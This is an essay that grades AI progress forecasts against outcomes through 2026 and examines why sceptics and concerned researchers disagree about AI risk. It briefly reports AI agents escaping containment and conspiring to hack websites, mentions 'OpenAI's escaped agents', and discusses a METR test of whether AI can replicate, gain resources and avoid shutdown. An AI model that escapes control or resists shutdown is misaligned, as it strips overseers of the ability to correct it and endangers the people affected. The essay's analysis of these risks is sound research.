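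One of Williams's reasons for doubt is that extraordinary events are rare. The superintelligence view predicts the largest and fastest change in human history within a few years, so a sensible person should start with a low probability and ask for strong evidence. But a low starting point can rise quickly. Someone who began at 1% and then saw evidence 20 times more likely if the view were true than if it were false should move to

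20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17%

Few governments would ignore a 17% chance of the largest change in history. Judging the strength of the evidence is harder, and people who agree on every fact in this debate can still disagree about it.

Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments, including his own, show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and less powerful, and its effects on society more gradual than believers in superintelligence expect. They don't show that the believers are wrong about where AI is heading, and he considers this hugely important.

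Being right about the direction sometimes helps very little, though. Someone who watched the Moon landing in 1969 and expected cities there by 2000 was right that space technology would keep improving, but a government that planned for those cities would have wasted its money. Williams's argument is stronger than this comparison suggests, because people can start preparing for powerful AI without assuming a date for its arrival, and some preparations, such as better security at AI companies, are useful however fast AI advances.

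Responsible scepticism is also hard to test unless sceptics say how slowly they expect AI to advance. A sceptic who predicts only that AI will arrive later than the most excited people think can be right for years, and will look wrong only when it arrives. If superintelligence came in 2045 instead of 2029, the sceptics would have been right about speed, but today's students would still spend much of their working lives with it.

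## Whose predictions have held up?

Many forecasts about AI specify an event and a date, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasters' accuracy.

FrontierMath is a benchmark of problems that might take a PhD student in mathematics several days, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real faults in software. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people for forecasts about 2025. Revenue in the table is annualised, meaning current monthly income times twelve.

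| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Did not happen |
| Superforecasters in a tournament | 2022 | 2.3% chance that AI reaches a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| Experts in the same tournament | 2022 | 8.6% chance of the same | Happened in July 2025 |
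| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Did not happen |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize kind in about 2054 (median) | Happened in September 2026 |
| Metaculus users | From December 2024 | 65.7% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| AI Digest respondents | Around January 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 80.9% |
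| AI Digest respondents | Around January 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earn $16 billion between them by the end of 2025 | $30.4 billion |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2025 | His company may be 18 months from solving a Millennium Prize Problem | OpenAI solved one in September 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | Did not happen |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | The leading AI company earns $38 billion by September 2026 | About $65 billion |
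| Benjamin Todd | 2025 | Most of the economy carries on as normal for a while | Right so far |
| LEAP experts | Summer 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LEAP experts | Late 2025 | 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | AI completes 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

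### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers are now known.

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the distance between a probability and what happened:

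Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' forecast of 8.6% scores 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

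Both groups also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), so bad luck is a less likely explanation than it would be for the 2.3% miss alone. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The four results all depended on how fast language models were improving, so they are better evidence of one large mistake about AI than of poor forecasting in general.

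The same people were too optimistic about green technology. They expected much cheaper hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their errors on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extends the current trend.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

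AI researchers were further off than the tournament's forecasters. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem (VentureBeat, *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*). When AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, the median for such a problem was about 2054, four years later than the earlier answer implied, but the wait turned out to be 21 months. The 2054 median comes from a review of recent forecasts by Benjamin Todd, who also forecasts for LEAP (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

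In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids flow. On October 6 OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses over the following days. Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two seemingly unrelated problems, and he called these solutions deeply creative. His example suggests that a system can do original work by applying known techniques in places that experts had missed.

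The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and others have since verified it independently. Williams thinks it might be the most important advance in mathematics in a century.

Companies choose which successes to announce, so it helps to have a test whose problems they didn't pick. First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems and 24 hours, with no human help, and had thirty experts grade the anonymised answers. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Each had solved two fewer in the previous round. The only system built on a model with downloadable weights solved none. The experts found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers, and they thought most of the systems' explanations were weak. These are real faults in a research paper, but they weren't what people were arguing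 about in 2022.

AI has already solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, which makes LEAP's forecasts for them look more wrong than they were. The median expert gave AI a 20% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2030. But LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts the solution, and that can't happen until two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. He will almost certainly score very well on that forecast.

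Mayland gave 40% for 2030, twice the median, mainly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously. He says part of a forecaster's job is deciding which experts to believe. The 17 forecasters in Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) gave a median of December 2035. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The Riemann proof might not count under these criteria, because a mathematician guided Claude.

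### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project filled its scenario with numbers that people could check later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compare the speed of real progress with the speed in the scenario. In its simplest form, the calculation is

pace = actual progress ÷ progress in the scenario

A pace of 100% means that real progress is as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The real score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace by this simple formula was about 19%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than in the scenario.

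In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Combining the predictions by category gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider combining by category a better indicator.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose a scenario contains six predictions about chips that are all at 100% of the predicted pace, one about valuations at 50% and one about research at 30%. The average of the eight predictions is 85%, but the average of the three categories is 60%. Averaging the predictions gives the most weight to the category with the most predictions, while averaging the categories can give one uncertain estimate as much weight as six good measurements.

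The choice affects the dates people draw from the grade. The scenario reaches superintelligence 32 months after its publication in April 2025. If progress continued at a constant pace, the real wait would be

32 months ÷ pace

That gives November 2029 at a pace of 58%, May 2029 at 65% and June 2028 at 84%. Before allowing for any help from AI in research, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in later years, which would delay these dates.

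A preliminary update in July raised the grade to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated a pace of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had seen the same record, but their median dates for an automated coder ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming development went as fast as technically feasible. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2027 to 2070.

Some of the grades also depend on what is counted as the scenario's prediction. The length of software tasks that AI could do was growing at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the group's original model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

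The worst grade, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the low score mostly reflected an overestimate of the speed-up in early 2025, which they had since corrected, rather than slow growth afterwards. Their reply gained some support in November, when METR's assessment of Anthropic led the group to an estimate about five months ahead of the scenario. A single average would have hidden both the early error and the later acceleration.

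*AI 2027* has done well overall for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast, although its forecasters graded it themselves. The grades cover only the part of the story before AI takes over research. A reader of Second Thoughts pointed out that *AI 2027* is two stories, one in which life goes on much as before until 2027 and one in which it then changes abruptly. Evidence for the first story is only weak evidence for the second.

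### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

In his October review, Todd argues that almost everybody underestimated how fast AI would progress over the previous 18 months. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic.

The FrontierMath and revenue forecasts both support him strongly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, only 23% of experts expected AI to score at least 90% on FrontierMath by 2030, but it passed that level in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion in July.

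Some of Todd's other figures need correcting. He writes that most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, and METR published AI's score of 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8. That score passed the public's median forecast of three hours but not the other two. The experts made their forecasts only that spring, so they still seem to have underestimated the pace, but by less than Todd suggests.

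Todd also says that AI reached 53% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33%. Both figures are far above the experts' forecast of 14% for the end of 2026. But the 33% is based on only 15 problems, so one more correct answer would have added nearly seven percentage points, and the exact size of the forecast's error is uncertain.

The ranking of superforecasters below experts fits the 2022 tournament much better than it fits the newer surveys. On LEAP's Millennium Prize question, the two groups' medians for 2030 were 20.5% and 20.4%. Superforecasters may have been slower to take AI seriously, but most of the gap between them and the experts had closed by 2025.

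"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the AI Digest respondents gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research. They underestimated AI at cybersecurity and at using a computer, but overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. The 15 forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) were 25 points too high. People who followed AI closely made errors in both directions about 2025, but very few of them foresaw AI's progress in mathematics in 2026.

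Todd admits that he gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

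Todd thinks he went wrong by assuming that the faster progress of 2024 would partly fade. He also thought in percentage points when he should have thought in multiples. If a score doubles every few months, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, and a benchmark that looks hopeless can be half solved a year later. Extending a trend this way fails when the trend changes, as it must when scores approach 100%, but it would have predicted results better than most experts' intuitions about which problems were hard.

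### What the gradualists got right

AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or total employment. This is the normal technology view's most important successful prediction so far, because AI has meanwhile become much better at mathematics and programming. But most forecasters predicted the same, including Todd, who argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and the upheaval in *AI 2027* starts later. The result counts against anyone who expected AI to transform the economy by now, but it is only weak evidence for gradual change over a sudden break in 2028.

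Hinton's forecast about radiologists was right that AI would become good at reading scans, but much less accurate about what hospitals would do with it. Some forecasters also expected a bigger political backlash than has occurred. AI Digest respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological progress as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared in his 2021 scenario.

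AI use at work has grown more slowly than benchmark scores. LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Todd puts the share at 5.7% for the end of 2025, and the national surveys found 5.3% in August 2026, so it would have to more than triple in about four years. Todd's own forecast of 12% by 2027 also looks doubtful, though he says it could still be on track, because the latest share is no higher than the one he started from.

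Driverless taxis may soon provide a cleaner test. They made about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. LEAP's median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which gives

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027

and about 17% in 2030. He compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to expand one city and one regulator at a time. If the 2027 figure is close to his, the gradualists will have a success that most experts did not share.

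Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events. That still holds, but the trained people's lead has almost gone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems have probably caught up with top human forecasters on a benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions settled so far favour short-term topics with plenty of data, where AI has an advantage. In a separate contest, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was about 20 points.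 Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

### Company predictions

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 prominent predictions by September 2026, of which five had come due. It counts one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a success and the other four as failures. Hinton, Musk and Amodei made one each of the failed predictions, and the fourth was Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

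One success in five is a poor estimate of how reliable company leaders are, because the site picks the most publicized predictions, which tend to be extreme. The verdict on Altman is also debatable. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, which suggests that at least some agents were being used for work. Amodei's claim has come close to being true at his own company, where AI writes about 90% of the code for that same product, but he was wrong about programmers worldwide in 2025.

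These cases mostly fit Todd's advice that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18. Hassabis's estimate also fits, since a rival solved a Millennium Prize Problem about 20 months after he spoke. The advice is more useful than ignoring company leaders, but it is generous, because a forecaster who is allowed three times as long is hard to prove wrong. The extra time also makes a big difference over longer periods. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected AGI within five years. Applying the same advice gives a range of 2030 to 2040, which includes the forecasts of many people who consider themselves sceptics.

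### Why benchmark forecasts don't settle the rest

Forecasters who predicted AI test scores well have been less accurate about social change. The AI Digest respondents predicted most benchmark scores well, but they expected about half as much revenue as AI companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from for social change than for benchmarks. It also warns that tests of AI research use much tidier tasks than those in real projects.

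The benchmark record also doesn't show whose long-term view is right. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Half of the AI Digest respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and they predicted the 2025 scores about as well as the half who expected this later.

Forecasts about danger are harder to score. The closest questions in the AI Digest survey were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category. OpenAI sells the models it rates, and its ratings describe what a model could help somebody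 do. They don't show whether people would lose control of it.

Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated existential risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared those estimates with each person's accuracy on the settled questions. The correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest, so forecasting accuracy doesn't favor either side on existential risk.

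The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks recent events should change people's minds anyway. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named some signs that it was time to panic, such as AI agents escaping containment, conspiring to hack websites and solving Millennium Prize Problems. All of these have now happened, and he is impatient with people who keep choosing new signs. He is right that someone who named these signs in advance should now be more worried, though how much more depends on which part of the danger they had doubted.

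Two people who use the three-part calculation of catastrophe from the start of this discussion might both have given very capable AI a 50% chance of arriving, and catastrophe a 50% chance if people lose control. One gives loss of control a 20% chance if such AI arrives, and the other 2%. Their estimates of P(doom) are

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.5%

Suppose they both conclude from the mathematics of 2026 that very capable AI is 90% likely. Their estimates rise to 9% and 0.9%. Both should be more worried, but their estimates still differ by a factor of ten, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence about whether people can control the system that found it.

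## What lies beneath the disagreement, and has debate narrowed it?

People may disagree about AI risk because they haven't listened to each other properly, or because they expect different things to happen over the next few years, in which case they can wait and see who was right. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested both explanations with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

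For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. They also recruited 11 "concerned" researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse of population or the economy lasting at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

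| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, but debate did little to narrow it. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. Both groups could state their opponents' case well when the researchers asked for the best arguments on each side, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

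### Questions that might narrow the gap by 2030

The participants then looked for "cruxes", near-term questions whose answers would change people's minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

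Rosenberg and colleagues work through the answers of a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, who start 22.7 points apart. If METR finds these abilities, they will be about 30.3 points apart, because the concerned participant will become much more worried and the sceptic hardly at all. If it doesn't, they will be 19.2 points apart. Together they give a positive finding a 22% chance, so

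expected gap = 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

Learning the answer should therefore narrow the gap by about one point. On the study's own logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is 5.35%. Nobody asked how several surprises together would change people's minds, so near-term events as a whole might explain more of the disagreement.

Some popular topics of argument hardly affected the forecasts. The median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government made testing of AI systems compulsory. Whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030 also made little difference. The median concerned participant put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. These were ten-minute forecasts, made before AI's mathematical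 results of 2026 astonished many experts. Still, they suggest that those results would have done little to settle this dispute.

Each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. For the concerned, the most informative question was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of catastrophe by 2030. If they did, the median estimate among the concerned would drop to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their estimates at all. (During 2026, Paul Christiano, one of the five, raised his estimates of the risk over the next few years.) The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried. Both groups' preferences may be reasonable rather than tribal, because someone with good judgement who changes their mind has probably learned something. But it means that new evidence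 has to convince two separate sets of trusted people.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median estimate of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that societies might decide against using powerful AI widely.

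Differences over speed explain only part of the disagreement. The sceptics also doubted that AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, and thought that killing everyone would be very hard. But "sceptic" is a misleading name, because they take the long-term danger seriously, and one of them called even a 1% risk high.

### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of a different disagreement, about how AI will affect the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast how the economy would do in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people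 at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or days.

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Even in that scenario, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3% a year in 2030, compared with 2.5% taking all scenarios into account. AI professionals expected 3.7% in the rapid scenario. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists' reasons included the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, and ageing populations.

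Two people can forecast different growth rates because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to affect the economy differently. The researchers separated these causes with a variance decomposition, which divides the total spread of forecasts into parts. Here is a simple example with two imaginary economists:

| | First economist | Second economist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 10% | 20% |
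| Growth if progress is rapid | 3% | 4% |
| Growth otherwise | 2% | 3% |

Their overall forecasts are

first: 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.1%

second: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 3% = 3.2%

The two economists' forecasts differ by 1.1 points, mostly because they disagree about the economy. If the first economist adopted only the second's view of AI progress, her forecast would rise by 0.1 points, to 2.2%, whereas if she adopted only his view of the economy instead, it would rise by a full point, to 3.1%.

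The study's method squares such differences and adds each person's own uncertainty. Suppose that both economists' forecasts for each scenario have a standard deviation of one percentage point, meaning that they expect to miss by roughly that much. The total variance is then

1.18 (own uncertainty) + 0.25 (economic effects) + 0.004 (AI capabilities) ≈ 1.43

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts of 2030 growth came from individuals being unsure, which accounted for 83.6% of the variance. Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about its capabilities for 0.3%. Among AI professionals, those two kinds of disagreement accounted for 14.3% and 0.5%, so most of the spread again came from individual uncertainty.

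Leaving that uncertainty aside, about 98% of the economists' disagreement, measured by variance, is about economic effects. Variance uses squared differences, which exaggerates the imbalance. In percentage points of growth, disagreement about effects spreads the forecasts about seven times as much as disagreement about capabilities.

The result also depends on the economists' belief that even rapid progress would add little to growth. The middle half of them gave the rapid scenario a 6.7% to 20% chance. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises a forecast by only 0.13 points. If it raised growth from 2% to 30%, a possibility some research discusses, the same move would add 3.7 points. So the study is good evidence about why economists disagree with each other, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with Kokotajlo, who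 expects far more from the same technology.

Karger and colleagues also note that two people may have imagined different machines when they read the word "rapid", which the method would wrongly count as disagreement about the economy. They think the effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, expecting faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

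A version of the survey sent to the LEAP panel in February 2026 supports the main finding. The median economist there gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the median in the first sample, yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5%. The two samples contained different people, so the higher median doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind about AI. But the result fits the idea that settling the economists' disagreement will take evidence about how businesses use AI models, not just better models.

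### What the rivals agreed on

In July 2025, supporters of the superintelligence view and the normal technology view spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then helped Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen write down what they agreed on, and Asterisk published the result in November 2025.

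All of them thought AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. When AI took over one task, people would move to others, and some other part of the work would limit the overall pace. They thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and AI unable to make new scientific discoveries independently. They agreed that if strong AGI did arrive within a decade, the world would be far from normal.

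They disagreed about how anyone could build strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can produce it, for instance by enlarging language models. They think developers would have to learn from how systems perform in the real world, which would limit the speed of progress. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts, contrasts AlphaZero's games against itself with Waymo's slow field trials. An AI accountant could likewise practise on millions of invented ledgers, but it might learn to cope with missing receipts and confused clients only by doing real work.

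Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected progress to speed up dramatically once AI fully automated AI research. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Despite this, all five wanted many of the same policies:

- People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and no current system should have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.
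- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine systems during training as well as afterwards.
- Governments should protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers, and hire enough technical experts to follow the industry.
- Governments should help useful AI products to spread, and watch for any company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret.

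### How the shared forecasts have fared

The forecast about new science has been the least accurate. Less than a year after the essay appeared, an OpenAI model had solved a Millennium Prize Problem. The First Proof results are better evidence that AI can work independently, because nobody helped the systems. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast failed more than two years early.

In the forecast's defence, people still chose the problems, and mathematics needs no experiments. Choosing what to study is a large part of science, and AI models still do poorly at some research tasks that require this judgement. On balance, the forecast was wrong about mathematics but could still prove right for chemistry, biology and other fields that depend on experiments. Both sides made the forecast, so its failure in mathematics doesn't directly favour either. It shows that they were cautious about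 the same thing, and agreement between rivals can make a forecast seem more reliable than it is.

The five writers also all expected that automating parts of AI research would speed up the research as a whole "but not dramatically so". That expectation is now in doubt because METR's central estimate of the recent speed-up at Anthropic looks dramatic, although the low end of its range would fit the essay well.

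The forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 no longer has everyone's support. By November 2026, some members of Kokotajlo and Lifland's group thought it more likely than not that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a standard very close to the essay's definition of strong AGI. The common ground has shrunk because one side changed its forecast after seeing new evidence.

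The forecasts about daily life have held up so far. People still do most jobs, and AI agents are still unreliable. The benchmark forecast is on course, although it was only that such scores were possible, which would have been hard to prove wrong.

The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic strengthen the case for the shared policies, but putting those policies into practice is harder. All five writers wanted the public to learn quickly about rapid improvements, yet Anthropic withheld much of METR's best evidence. A company can support openness in general and still have a strong reason to keep a particular discovery secret.

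### Different starting points

Some of the disagreement comes from what people assume before they look at evidence about AI. In the 2023 study, the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been a disaster for others, as it was for large mammals on most continents when humans appeared. Both patterns are real, but neither group could prove that its own was the right one for AI.

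The two groups also made opposite assumptions about what happens by default. Many sceptics said that a long list of things would have to go wrong before humanity died out. One concerned participant replied that survival was the outcome that needed a long list of things to go right. Suppose that the list has five items either way. If catastrophe needs five failures, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, then

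P(catastrophe) = 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.1%

If survival needs five successes, each with a 95% chance, then

P(catastrophe) = 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

These invented numbers are close to the two groups' actual medians. None of the individual probabilities looks extreme, so two reasonable people can reach estimates that differ more than 200-fold because they disagree about which outcome needs explaining.

A low starting estimate also limits how much someone can expect to change their mind. A consistent person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Even an open-minded sceptic may expect most news to barely change their estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues cite this limit as one reason their near-term questions changed the sceptics' estimates so little.

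Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on anyone who treats AI as an exception to the history of technology. In their 2025 guide, they call the rival positions worldviews, in which assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and predictions support each other. They think this makes a middle ground hard to find, and that their own view, if wrong, is more likely to be entirely wrong than wrong in a few details.

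Narayanan and Kapoor's exchanges with Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, illustrate the problem. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement central and was surprised that they barely discussed it. They gave it little space because they think most limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system. Alexander also disputed their prediction about the limits of AI forecasting, arguing that there is no evolutionary reason for humans to be the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor count people's tools and training as part of human ability, so for them a limit on the human brain isn't a limit on human forecasting. When supporters of *AI 2027* ask them to describe 2035 or 2045, they decline because they don't think anyone can usefully predict that far ahead.

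They are right that someone can't just pick the most comfortable premises from each side. But a person who is unsure which worldview is correct can consistently give one a 70% chance and the other 30%, and for a government that may be the most useful position. Many people already hold views somewhere in between. By the end of the 2023 study, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%.

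### What would change their minds

The 2023 participants gave unusually specific answers. The table shows how events before 2030 would change the estimate of each group's median member, starting from 0.1% for the sceptics and 25% for the concerned.

| Event by 2030 | Whose estimate | New chance of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | Sceptics | 1.3% |
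| METR finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 1% |
| Most people who have studied the problem carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | Concerned | 2% |
| A capable language model provably never describes violence, whatever the prompt | Concerned | 8% |
| Countries enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | Concerned | 9% |
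| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Concerned | 40% |

The sceptics mostly want to see danger demonstrated, while the concerned want a theory that explains why AI will be safe. But some of the evidence that would worry the sceptics would arrive only after many people had died. The METR question is more useful because answering it could give a warning before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's escaped agents make a "yes" more plausible than it looked in 2023, but an evaluator would still have to conclude that AI has all three abilities.

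Narayanan and Kapoor have said what would count against their view, though less precisely. In the joint essay, they accept that it will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. They have also conceded that recursive self-improvement would be evidence against it. By that standard, METR's finding that AI is already speeding up AI research should make them somewhat less confident, even though people still direct the work.

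The joint essay names no observation that would make Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen give up their view. But they do revise their forecasts in response to evidence, as they did in November. If AI's contribution to research stopped growing for a year or two, they would presumably have to predict later dates.

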